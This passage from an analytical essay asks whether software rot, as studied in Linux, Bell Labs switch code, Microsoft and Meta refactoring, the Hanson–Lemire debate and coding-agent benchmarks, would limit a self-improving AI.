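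Laws II and VII, on which the analogy with AI depends most, are among the most disputed. The open-source studies do not establish the conclusion that Herraiz and colleagues draw from them, that further changes do not become more difficult. Godfrey and Tu, like Robles and colleagues, inferred from growth rates that complexity was not a problem, without measuring how much work the growth had taken. In Turski's model, enough extra effort makes growth accelerate even as each addition gets harder.

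### Why Linux could keep growing

The type of code that developers added explains much of this growth. By 2000 more than 60% of the kernel consisted of drivers, programs that let it operate a particular device such as a network card. A driver translates standard requests from the kernel into instructions for its device and rarely interacts with other drivers. A thousand drivers that each connect only to the core have a thousand connections to maintain, whereas a thousand parts that all interact with one another would have 499,500. Robles and colleagues found that most groups of drivers grew at a steady rate while the number of groups kept rising. Total growth can therefore accelerate even if each group grows at a constant rate. For example, ten groups that each gain 1,000 lines a year add 10,000 lines, and twenty such groups add 20,000.

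Line counts also exaggerate how much code the developers had to deal with at once. Godfrey and Tu estimated that any working copy of the kernel uses only 15 to 50% of the source files, because each computer needs only the code for its own processor and devices. Many old drivers stay in the source code for the few people who still need them. Hardly anyone maintains these drivers, so they barely test law II. The central subsystems, which almost every copy needs, made up a very small part of the total.

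The developers' way of releasing and testing code probably helped too. Godfrey and Tu describe many developers finding faults by running each other's code, with little systematic testing. In all the development lines that Israeli and Feitelson studied, releases were typically less than ten days apart, so each contained few changes and a new fault was easier to trace. When the developers tried to put too many new features into version 2.4, they ran into long delays, much as IBM had with its largest releases of OS/360. With version 2.6 they moved to regular releases every two or three months. Feitelson's *Perpetual Development* describes the kernel as growing continuously, with separate maintenance for the versions in everyday use.

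The number of people working on the kernel also grew. The credits listed over 300 contributors by January 2000, and thousands had taken part by the end of Israeli and Feitelson's study. Companies such as IBM contributed large pieces of code written by their own staff. But having more people probably does not fully explain the growth. The kernel was about 35 times as large at the end of 2004 as in version 1.0, and under Turski's rule even a constant rate of growth would then have required more than 1,200 times the effort. The independence of the drivers must have made most additions much easier than that rule assumes.

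An AI could limit its own complexity in a similar way if most of its changes added separate tools behind a stable interface. Linux is a less encouraging example for an AI that keeps rewriting the central code that all its other parts depend on, because the kernel's developers added comparatively little to the kernel's own central code.

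## A telephone exchange's software, where decay was measured as the cost of change

Researchers who tested the laws on open-source programs mostly counted lines, branches and connections, which didn't show whether the developers' work was getting harder. Eick, Graves and colleagues, a group based partly at Bell Laboratories, had records that came closer to showing this. Their 2001 paper, *Does Code Decay?*, examined the change history of a fifteen-year-old system that ran telephone switches, the machines that connect calls. Nearly all of the system's developers felt the code was getting harder and more expensive to maintain, and the group wanted to know if they were right.

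The system had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. Eick and colleagues analysed one of its fifty or so subsystems, which had about 2,500 files in 100 modules and had undergone some 27,000 changes.

### Decay as the cost of change

Eick and colleagues say code has decayed if it is harder to change than it should be. They judge difficulty by the developers' hours, the calendar time and the quality of the result. Because the company held its developers to deadlines and quality standards, they expected difficulty to show up mainly as extra hours. On this definition, a program can work perfectly and still be decayed. It can also gain value as it decays, since the additions that damage its structure are also the ones users wanted.

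The effort needed to change software is much more relevant to the argument about AI than the software's size or complexity, because upkeep will slow a self-modifying AI down only if its improvements take more and more effort.

Eick and colleagues admit that "than it should be" is hard to pin down. Some code is difficult to change because its job is difficult, and later changes may be more ambitious than earlier ones. The switch's designers, for example, had assumed that telephones stay in one place. Adding mobile phones was hard because it broke that assumption. It could also leave the code harder to change afterwards, and only this lasting damage counts as decay.

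Eick and colleagues list time pressure, low morale and staff turnover among the causes of decay, and an AI might escape some of these. They also list a design that no longer suits what people want from the system, and there is no obvious reason an AI would avoid that.

### Four signs of decay

The clearest trend was that changes spread across more files. In 1989 fewer than 2% of changes touched more than one file, and by 1996 more than 5% did, a statistically significant increase. Eick and colleagues note that some of the increase may reflect the subsystem's growth. A reorganisation could also have contributed, because one of the organisations working on the system stopped assigning developers their own modules and assigned them whole features instead. A developer who owns a feature edits whatever files it needs, so a single change can cover more files even if the code hasn't become more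 tangled.

To study modularity, the group drew maps that placed modules close together if developers often changed them together. The map for 1988 had two distinct clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. The distance between them, relative to how spread out each one was, fell from 6.43 at the end of 1988 to 3.77 a year later and 3.56 in 1996, when the clusters were no longer visible. The separation did break down, but over nine tenths of the fall came in 1989, the same year that changes to several files were at their rarest. That doesn't look much like slow, steady decay. (The maps were cumulative, however, so older changes may have hidden some of the later movement.)

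The group also tried to predict from earlier records how many faults developers would fix in each module over two years. In their best model, every past change adds to a module's expected faults. Large changes add more, and the effect of a change shrinks by about half each year. Once the model included the size and date of each change, adding the module's length or complexity did not improve it. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, by Graves, Karr and colleagues, gives a fuller account of this work and also reports that change history was generally more useful than measurements of the code.

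This is good evidence that faults follow change, and another reason to distrust complexity scores as a measure of decay. It is much weaker evidence that the burden grows over time. Suppose each year's changes add 100 units of risk, and that risk halves every year. The total is then 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which never passes 200. Faults would depend mostly on how fast developers had been changing the code recently. The model also compares modules only within one period, so it can't show whether the whole subsystem became more prone to faults.

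The evidence on effort was the weakest, although effort matters most to the definition of decay. The company had recorded hours only for whole features, such as call waiting, and the group had data for just 54 of them. Features that touched more files took more hours, which suggests that spreading changes across files added work. But the model explained only 38% of the variation, and features with more edits strangely seemed to need less work. Eick and colleagues traced this to about five features that had taken a lot of work and very few edits. Removing the term for edits cut the model's explanatory power almost in half, so they kept it and called the results suggestive. The model also has no term for the date, so it cannot show that the effort needed for a change rose over time.

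Eick and colleagues concluded that the code was decaying, and they expected the code of any sufficiently large project to decay too. They did not find dramatic or widespread decay, which they thought unsurprising in a successful product that could still take new features. That success is also a problem with the sample, because a system that had become impossible to change would probably not have lasted long enough to supply fifteen years of records. The group knew of such systems only from anecdotes.

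### The price of a similar change

Two members of the group had already directly estimated the trend in the effort each change took. Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, studied eleven of the best developers in one part of the same organisation. All had at least seven years of experience at the start, and they completed 2,794 changes over 45 months.

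Time sheets showed how much each developer had worked in a month but not how much went into each change. Graves and Mockus therefore began by dividing each month's work equally among the changes that the developer had open. They fitted a model to these rough figures, used its predictions to divide the months again, and rescaled the results to match the time sheets. They repeated this until the figures settled. The final model was:

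effort = constant × developer × purpose × size^0.26 × 1.21^years

Size is the number of individual edits in a change. Purpose matters because fixing a fault took about 1.8 times as much effort as an equally large addition of new code. The last term means that a similar change took about 20% more effort with each year, which compounds to roughly double over 45 months.

This is a direct but imprecise estimate of the quantity that the AI argument depends on. The plausible range is 5% to 39% a year, so by the end of the period a change might have taken a fifth more effort than at the start, or well over three times as much. Graves and Mockus also asked seven of the developers to rate some of their own changes as easy, medium or hard. The estimates distinguished the hard changes from the rest, but not the easy ones from the medium ones.

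The measured effort per change could also have risen for reasons other than decay. Earlier research found that developers in this organisation spent only about 47% of their time coding, and the method assumes that this share stays the same. If the eleven developers spent a growing share of each month in meetings or helping colleagues, their changes would appear to take more effort. Their managers may also have given them harder work over time.

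Even if the 20% figure is right, it is hard to apply to AI. A team whose capacity grew by more than 20% a year could still complete more changes every year. But Eick and colleagues attribute decay to changes rather than age, so an AI that changed its own code far more often than these developers changed theirs might go through years of decay in a few weeks.

Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2023), in *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?*, looked for a slowdown in four open-source projects and found none. They collected 283,235 code reviews from Blender, FreeBSD, LLVM and Mozilla, covering an average of about seven years per project. The code typically grew by 3 to 17% a year, but the time between submitting a change and merging it mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. This is evidence against the idea that every large project gets slower. But the time to merge is a poor measure of effort,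 because it starts only after a developer has written the change. Reviewers may also take about the same time to get to a change whatever state the code is in, as Kudrjavets and colleagues point out.

### Whether upkeep pays

The growing effort needed to change code would matter less if developers could easily reduce it again. One of the largest attempts to do so was at Microsoft, where a dedicated team spent several years reducing the dependencies between Windows binaries, the program and library files that make up the system. The team assigned each binary to a layer, and an automatic check stopped other developers from submitting changes that broke the layering. *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) compared the binaries in Windows Vista with those in its successor, Windows 7.

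Most binaries had fewer faults after release in Windows 7 than in Vista. The reduction was about 12% greater in the quarter of modified binaries that the team had refactored most than in the other modified binaries. The results for dependencies are less impressive than the paper's abstract suggests. On average, each modified binary became connected to more binaries than before. In the most refactored quarter, that number rose by 39% of the average increase, compared with 72% in the quarter that developers had changed most often for any reason. So refactoring seems to have slowed the growth of dependencies in most of these binaries without reversing it.

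Kim and colleagues say that they found a correlation and that something else may have caused the improvement, such as the developers' skill or the kinds of features in Windows 7. If a team refactors its worst code, that code will probably look better later anyway, because an unusually bad spell tends to end. This is less of a concern here than usual, because the Windows team had not concentrated on the binaries with the most faults in Vista. More importantly, Kim and colleagues did not measure whether later changes took less effort, so their results can't show that the refactoring saved more effort than it took.

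Other evidence on faults is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite one group that found fewer defects after periods of heavy refactoring and another that found more bug reports. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 328 Microsoft engineers, 77% of whom named new bugs as a risk of refactoring.

Some studies did measure effort. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2005 case in which Geppert and colleagues followed the restructuring of 30,000 lines in a system of 7 million. The restructured code did the same job in half the length, faults reported by users almost disappeared, and each later change took 11% less effort. At that rate, a clean-up that takes as much effort as 50 ordinary changes would save that much effort after about 450 more. The same clean-up could be well worth doing in code that developers change every day but a waste of effort in code they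 rarely touch, so Mockus and colleagues advise starting with the code that changes most.

Mockus and colleagues' own results at Meta, which owns Facebook, look much better. One part of the company made over a thousand clean-up changes in six months. They report that the median time to write a change to the affected files fell by 41% to 77%, depending on the type of clean-up, from the three months before to the three months after. Changes also caused fewer outages after some types of clean-up, but the size of this effect is uncertain. For the removal of dead code, the published odds ratio is 5.2, but the percentages printed with it give about 2.4.

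The clean-up alone probably doesn't explain the whole 77% fall. Mockus and colleagues had no comparison group for writing time, and the files may have been in the middle of difficult work beforehand. In the files that developers simplified, 72% of the changes came before the clean-up. Developers were using these files quite differently afterwards, and the remaining changes may just have been easier. A more convincing test would be to choose at random which files to clean up, then compare the effort of later changes in both groups.

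Meta's records also give a rough idea of how much upkeep a large company does. About 14% of changes had words such as "remove", "clean" or "refactor" in their titles or tags, and the company's guideline is for teams to spend 20 to 30% of their effort on improving code and tools. The Microsoft engineers reported spending about 13 hours a month on refactoring, or 8% of a 160-hour month. The OS/360 records had no such figures. The Meta and Microsoft figures are snapshots that measure different things, and testing whether upkeep takes a growing share of effort would require following one system for years.

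How often the work has to be repeated also matters. One Meta engineer had split up a troublesome file, but colleagues kept adding to it as before. In *Analyzing the ripple effects of refactoring*, Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 850,000 refactorings in open-source Java projects. Most had effects that lasted through fewer than ten later refactorings of the same type in the same class (a unit of Java code). Some structural refactorings lasted through more than 190, though the longer-lasting ones became increasingly prone to defects. Robredo and colleagues measured how much of the refactored code survived, but not how long it stayed easier to change. A developer who replaces a refactored line may be building on the earlier improvement rather than undoing it.

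## Hanson and Lemire on whether an artificial mind would age like software

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as a software engineer for nine years, thinks that refactoring can only delay the decay of a large program. He sees the same decay, or "rot", in brains, companies and legal systems, and expects it in artificial minds too. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), and saw no reason why an AI couldn't keep learning almost forever.

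Under Lehman's second law, complexity grows unless developers do enough upkeep. Hanson makes a stronger claim in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that nobody knows how to prevent rot in most complex systems at a remotely reasonable cost. Some software designers report stopping it completely, but he thinks these cases mostly involve small and simple systems, stable surroundings or enormous amounts of redesign.

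### How adaptation might cause rot

By 2012, Hanson had hypothesized that a system that adapts to one set of circumstances tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He explains how this happens in Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. Engineers build a large program from modules so that they can change one without changing the rest. But when the hardware changes or customers want a new feature, the work seldom fits inside one module, so programmers make matching changes in several. Anyone who later changes one of those modules has to change the others to match. As these dependencies build up, each change takes more work, and eventually people throw the program away and start again.

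Suppose an online shop's program handles prices only in dollars. So that the shop can sell in Europe, programmers add a currency code to the price list, the tax calculation and the receipts. If someone later changes how the price list stores that code, the tax calculation and the receipts stop working until someone updates them too.

Callard asked why programmers don't make such changes in a way that doesn't rely on the match. Hanson admitted he had no good answer, and said it was intuitively clear to anyone who had written a lot of software. This is a gap in the argument, because programmers often can avoid relying on the match. The shop, for example, could put everything about currencies into one module that the other parts use. Hanson agrees that general designs like this slow rot, but he says they are hard to find and people usually don't bother to look. If that is why software rots,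 an AI that could search for good designs with little effort might have much less trouble with rot.

Hanson repeated his view in August 2025 on the podcast *Commit & Push*. Scalable Path's accompanying article, *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, distinguishes rot from technical debt. Technical debt is the extra work that cutting corners creates later, and a team can clear it, whereas rot builds up even when programmers write clean code. The article says that growing interdependence makes changes "exponentially harder", and that in Hanson's view very few systems last 40 to 50 years without a complete restart.

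Hanson offers no measurements for either claim. Graves and Mockus estimated that the effort needed to change telephone software rose 20% a year. Such exponential growth could hardly continue for 40 years, because a change would then take almost 1,500 times as much effort as at the start. Any program that lasts that long must therefore decay more slowly, or its developers must undo much of the damage.

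### Brains, companies and species

Hanson's favourite example outside software is the human brain. As people age, they know more but find it harder to learn new kinds of things. He suspects that learning itself causes this, because it keeps adding connections between the things a person knows. But as Lemire points out, old brains also lose neurons and suffer other physical damage, which an artificial mind would not. Lemire adds that older people have less reason to learn new skills if they can already make a living from their old ones. Mental decline in old age is therefore weak evidence that learning makes a mind inflexible.

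Companies are a closer comparison because they have no cells to age. A young company has few rules. As it grows, it invents procedures, and its design, manufacturing and marketing departments come to rely on each other's habits. *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), the podcast's page for the episode, quotes Hanson as saying that half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, wasn't on the list 20 years ago. That figure doesn't show that companies decay, because half would also be gone after 20 years if 3.4% of them dropped out every year regardless of age. Hanson makes the same distinction on his blog, noting that a system that doesn't decay can still die. Old companies grow more slowly than young ones, which is better evidence for his view, though they may also have run out of new customers.

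Hanson expects that people have given too little thought to software rot if they imagine that a simple, general learning algorithm will soon produce a superintelligence that improves itself forever and never loses its values. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of "ems", which are software copies of human brains. In it, he guesses that an em would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that a fresh scan of a young human would have to replace it.

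Rot would seriously limit a single mind meant to last forever, but a fresh mind can continue the research of the one it replaces. Hanson's argument that rot would slow self-improvement therefore also depends on replacement taking a lot of resources.

Some generalist species are the one clear exception to rot that Hanson recognises, because they keep their ability to adapt over very long periods. A beetle species specialised for the desert may cope badly if its home turns to jungle, while a generalist species can go on adapting. If every species lost flexibility as it adapted, he argues, life as a whole would have become steadily worse at adapting. The only long-term survivors would be descendants of species that had stayed unchanged in a few stable places, a pattern biologists don't see.

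Hanson thinks it more likely that evolution has kept using a lot of resources to prevent rot than that it found design principles that do so with few. If it had found such principles, it would be odd that individual animals still age. One commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that the exception exists, since the species with many descendants may just have been lucky. Another suggested that copying explains it. If each repair of a single organism has a 5% chance of going fatally wrong, the organism has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 repairs, but a species that makes thousands of copies needs only a few of them to work.

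An AI could use the same method, since it can copy itself and discard the copies that a change has damaged. But the damage Hanson has in mind is a loss of adaptability, which may not show in a copy's current performance. An AI that always kept its highest-scoring copy might therefore end up with one that does well at its current tasks but adapts poorly to new ones.

### Lemire's case for software that improves with age

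Programmers often use the term "bit rot" for software that stops working because nobody updates it as the systems around it change. Lemire accepts that this happens, but he objects to the idea that the updates themselves damage software. If they did, an AI might have to limit how much it learned in order to live a long time.

Lemire's main counterexamples are Linux and the Apache web server, which programmers have modified heavily for decades. Linux began as a way of running Unix on one type of personal computer and now runs on phones and supercomputers, and Lemire calls it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He makes a milder version of this claim about the Oracle database and the Java programming language. Start-ups also rely on old software. If a web server or database became inflexible with age, each new company would have to rewrite it before using it, and starting a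 company would cost millions of dollars more.

Lemire credits this mainly to modularity and abstraction. When he wrote, the Linux kernel had over 20 million lines of code written by more than 14,000 programmers, far more than anyone could remember. But if a phone's sound stops working, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines. Abstraction lets a programmer write a music player without thinking about the sound chip. However, a mistake at any level of abstraction can cause strange behaviour at the levels above, and Lemire concedes that this may limit how many levels a system can have.

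He thinks a mind can work in a similar way. He once taught himself a method for checking whether a number is divisible by 7, found a better one while teaching his son, and has now almost forgotten the first. The old method doesn't interfere with the new one. If an artificial mind can drop what it no longer uses, learning need not make it more tangled.

Lemire also proposes a test. If Hanson is right, it should be possible to measure a program's "software age", meaning the damage programmers have done by working on it. Heavily developed programs such as Linux should then age faster than programs that people rarely change. Lemire believes the opposite.

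This comparison would be hard to interpret, because the best programs attract the most developers. Linux could be in better condition than a neglected program because it was well designed to begin with, even if each update did some harm. Graves and Mockus estimated how much the effort per change rose, which is a better measure of software aging and gives Hanson some support.

Two readers' comments on Lemire's post also support Hanson. Andre Vellino wrote that the software in Nortel's telephone switches became more brittle as it grew, until almost everything in it depended on everything else. Nortel did a lot of refactoring, which one director compared to changing the wheels on a moving truck. Its programmers had also often copied a colleague's feature and edited the parts they understood. Vellino still thought that software smart enough to build new software would solve the problem.

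The other reader, Alex, said that Linux had become harder to change. In the early days, a developer who disliked an interface could change it. By the time of the discussion, changing one meant dealing with hundreds of device drivers, countless installed copies and thousands of programmers used to the old interface. Lemire replied that students with little experience had written Linux modules for him, and that keeping old interfaces is a choice.

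Lemire uses "flexible" to mean how many things Linux can do, while Alex uses it to mean how easily someone can change it. A program can gain uses while becoming harder to change, because each new use adds people and code that rely on the current design. Hanson's hypothesis is about ease of change, so the spread of Linux to phones and supercomputers doesn't refute it.

### Architecture and content

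Hanson answered Lemire about a year later, in mid-2016, with *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias. His answer depends on distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else, though he allows that the difference is a matter of degree. The architecture becomes harder to change as it grows and as people fit more content to it.

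In Linux, the drivers are content and the interface they all use is architecture. A developer who changes the interface may have to edit every driver.

Hanson thinks Lemire's examples lasted because their core architecture never had to change. If an architecture suits a stable problem, people can keep building on it for decades, and hardly anyone will bother to start a rival. But once a large system needs a different architecture, its owners mostly have to start again. Lemire had argued that programmers, especially young ones, like to start from scratch because they find writing code more fun than reading it. Hanson replies that people start from scratch far too often for that to be the only reason.

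The distinction fits the growth of Linux, and it explains why Lemire's start-ups are weak evidence, since a company that builds a website on Apache is only adding content. But part of Hanson's claim, that architecture is hard to change, is true by definition if architecture means the part that is hard to change. The claim is informative only if the difficulty grows with use. It would also help to identify a system's architecture in advance. Otherwise Hanson can explain any old program that thrives by saying its problem must have been stable, even if the program moved from desktop computers to phones.

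A commenter in *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion on Hanson's blog, noticed another difficulty. An architecture can lose flexibility because people have adapted it to particular content, or it may never have been flexible enough for the new situation. Oracle's database looks like the second case, since some companies replaced it because its designers had not built it to run on thousands of servers. In principle, developers could tell the two cases apart by trying to adapt the current version of a program and a copy from many years ago to the same new purpose. If both are equally hard to adapt, the years of modification did not make the program less flexible.

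Hanson and Lemire also disagree about what replacing old code achieves. Lemire says very little of the original Linux code probably survives, because programmers have rewritten it piece by piece, and he regards the result as the same system in good health. Hanson accepts that gradual replacement works, but says it too only postpones the end. He is also sceptical of sudden replacement, because the old system keeps changing while the team builds the new one, so the new one lags behind.

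Neither side measured how much work the changes took, so their examples can't settle the question.

Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about whether neural networks have enough architecture to rot. One argued that ordinary code breaks when a change is only half made, whereas a network still works after each small step of training, so it can move gradually from an old task to a new one. Another replied that networks have less architecture than programs but still have some, and that a network designing complex systems would run into the same trouble as human designers.

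### Lanier, Allen and Lambert on related limits

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had made a similar argument in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000. He called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". Large programs fill up with old code, and parts written in different contexts turn out to be subtly incompatible. Programmers under time pressure make this worse, since planning ahead mostly benefits whoever works on the code next. Lanier thought much of this might happen even if the programmers weren't human.

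His best-known illustration is less relevant to rot. Ten years earlier, a program that indexed the files on his laptop had taken about an hour, and on a far faster laptop it now took all night. He blames this partly on the amount of data, which had grown faster than the computer's reading speed. That could slow down even a program that nobody had ever modified.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, proposed that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards advanced AI: the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, quotes a summary of Allen's argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). The summary also cites a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900, but this is poor evidence about AI because the number of patents depends on law and business as well as on how hard inventing is. Allen's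 brake differs from rot because, if the remaining discoveries are difficult, a clean new program will not make them easier.

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a runaway. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because of losses at several points:

- AI agents are good at improving a single measurable result, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers balance many goals at once, and a better score doesn't always make a model more useful.
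- Adding agents helps less and less. They tend to have similar ideas, and people have to supervise them. Someone who can direct four agents may not be able to direct forty.
- Computing power for research costs billions of dollars, and people in companies will go on arguing over who gets it.

For the second point Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

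1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast.

Lambert's frictions would affect a new system as much as an old one, whereas the burden in Lehman's second law comes from earlier changes. Lambert also says that building a leading model keeps getting more complex, which is closer to Lehman's law, but he gives no measurements. His frictions might also weaken as AI improves. If models learn to choose experiments and supervise other agents, human attention will no longer limit the number of agents in the same way.

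### An illustration of growth under a maintenance burden

A simple model shows how much depends on the growth of an AI's capacity for work. It starts from Turski's rule that a program's growth equals the effort put into it divided by the square of its size, S. Now suppose that the program is an AI which works on itself, so that its effort rises with its size as cSᵏ, where c and k are constants. Then

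dS/dt = cSᵏ / S² = cSᵏ⁻²

The table takes c = 1 and a starting size of 1, and gives the time that each doubling takes.

| k | Effort when size doubles | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 2.3 | 18.7 | 149 | Cube root of time |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.5 | 6 | 24 | Square root of time |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 | 2 | 4 | Linear |
| 3 | 8 times | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Exponential |
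| 4 | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Runaway |

When k is above 3, the size becomes infinite in a finite time, which is time 1 in the last row. No real system could do that, so the model must fail before then. But in every row, each time the program doubles in size, a new unit of code takes four times as much effort to add. Rising effort per unit is therefore compatible with slow, steady or explosive growth.

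The threshold of 3 comes from the square in Turski's rule, which Linux does not seem to have followed. If modularity kept the effort per new unit constant, as Lemire hopes, growth would be exponential at k = 1 and runaway at any higher k.

The model so far has no cost for keeping existing code in order. If each unit needs a fixed amount of upkeep, u, then only the remaining effort produces growth:

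dS/dt = (E − uS) / S²

If effort stays constant at E and each module needs u of upkeep, the program can't grow beyond E/u modules. For example, an AI with 1,000 hours of work a month, and modules that each need 2 hours of upkeep a month, stops growing at 500 modules. At 250 modules, upkeep already takes half of its time.

If effort grows with size, the cap can disappear. Upkeep's share of the effort is uS/cSᵏ, which stays constant when k is 1 and falls as the program grows when k is more than 1. With k = 2, the share halves each time the program doubles in size. The AI must still begin with more capacity than its upkeep requires, or it can't grow at all. The cap returns for k below 2 if upkeep per unit also rises in proportion to size, as it might in a program where everything depends on everything else.

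The model's biggest weakness is that size is not the same as intelligence. An AI could become more capable by deleting code, or by training new weights without adding code. It could also double its code and become no more capable. Nobody knows the value of k, or whether a single number could describe the relationship between size and intelligence.

AI could reduce the effect of software rot by making rewrites faster. Suppose each change to a program makes every later change take 0.01 hours longer, and a rewrite removes this extra time but takes 5,000 hours. Rewriting after every 1,000 changes then minimizes the total time. The rewrite adds 5 hours per change and rot adds another 5 on average, for a total of 10 hours. If AI cuts the rewrite to 50 hours, the best interval falls to 100 changes and the total to 1 hour per change. Rot would continue at the same rate but slow the work much less.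 However, a larger program takes longer to rewrite, so this advantage could shrink as the AI grows.

If Hanson is right about AI systems, a given kind of change should take more effort as the number of earlier changes grows, even when the same model does the work. Upkeep should also take a growing share of the total effort, not just a growing amount, which could simply mean that the system is larger. For the same total cost, a system rebuilt from scratch should eventually do better than one that developers or an AI keep modifying. Allen's and Lambert's limits could slow both systems equally, so a consistent advantage for the rebuilt system would be the clearest sign of rot.

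## Coding agents that keep extending their own code

Coding agents allow a cleaner test of the analogy than human teams do, because the same model can extend the same program many times without staff turnover or meetings. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that does this. It tests 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, or checkpoints, with 196 in total.

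The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and must extend its own earlier program. It keeps no memory of previous conversations, so it can learn about its past decisions only from the code. The specifications describe what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the agent never sees the tests.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. Later versions must also search JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, fix what they find, and finally handle three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have a lot to rewrite.

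Nobody uses these programs, but each new specification creates the pressure to change that users normally create, so law II should apply to them.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a "mass", which combines its McCabe score with its length:

mass = McCabe score × √(lines of code)

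Erosion is then

erosion = mass of functions scoring above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | McCabe score | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only A scores above 10, so erosion is 72/100 = 0.72. If the agent builds the next feature into A, adding 8 branches and 28 lines, A's mass rises to 20 × 8 = 160 and erosion to 160/188 = 0.85. If it instead splits the original A into two functions that score 6 and 7, erosion falls to zero, although the program still has the same number of branches.

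Verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = wasteful or duplicated lines / all lines

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a needless check for an empty list. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. Neither measure shows how much effort the next change will take, which is what decay meant in the telephone study.

### How the programs changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its McCabe score rose from 13 to 92. At first the function used a standard library to read the user's options. By the end it read them in its own loop, with nearly the same pair of branches repeated for each of seven options. A programmer would normally have moved the repeated code into one shared function.

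No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The average cost of a checkpoint was 2.2 times as high at the end of a problem as at the start.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs. Erosion also rose about five times as fast in the agents' programs, by 0.026 per checkpoint compared with 0.005 per sampled commit (a recorded change to the code) in the projects.

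Comparing levels is more convincing than comparing speeds, because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while two sampled commits may be days or years apart. The human projects had also survived long enough to have a history, and their developers had presumably done some maintenance during that time.

Newer models did not consistently write tidier code:

| Model | Checkpoints fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
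|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's models improved a lot over these releases, while Anthropic's got slightly worse. So tidier code doesn't seem to follow automatically from greater ability.

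### Harder tasks or worse code

The cost would probably have risen even without a maintenance burden, because later specifications add features on top of the old ones and a longer program takes more reading. An appendix to the benchmark paper supports this explanation. The cost of the next checkpoint had a correlation of 0.50 with the program's length but only 0.17 with erosion, the benchmark's main measure of decay. Erosion also had almost no correlation with whether the program passed its next tests, so it is a poor guide to how hard the next change will be.

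The low pass rates partly result from the scoring. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make the agent fail every later checkpoint. The pass rate for the main requirements alone also fell, from 64.6% to 35.5%, but that may be because later requirements are harder.

A better test is to give an agent the same task twice, starting from different code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. For the second and third tasks, each agent started once from the project developers' code and once from its own. With five agent systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

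Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. Differences in task difficulty can't explain the gap, because the tasks were identical. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs started from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

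Agents did worse when starting from their own code mostly because it was already broken, rather than because it was tangled. In about two thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier task, and agents almost never repaired these failures. In the remaining cases, the disadvantage disappeared, with agents completing the new task without breaking the old ones 56.6% of the time from their own code and 54.3% from the developers' code. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used about 3% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) on its own code, which could be due to chance.

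This is closer to Yampolskiy's worry about errors piling up from one generation to the next than to Lehman's second law. It may also be easier to fix, because the agents never saw the tests for earlier tasks. An agent that kept tests for everything it had built could check that its old features still worked.

However, each agent had made at most two earlier changes, and the developers' versions of these changes had a median length of only 17 lines. Pan and colleagues show that working code from an agent is not immediately harder to build on, but they could not have detected a burden that appears only after hundreds of changes.

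### What happens when agents clean up

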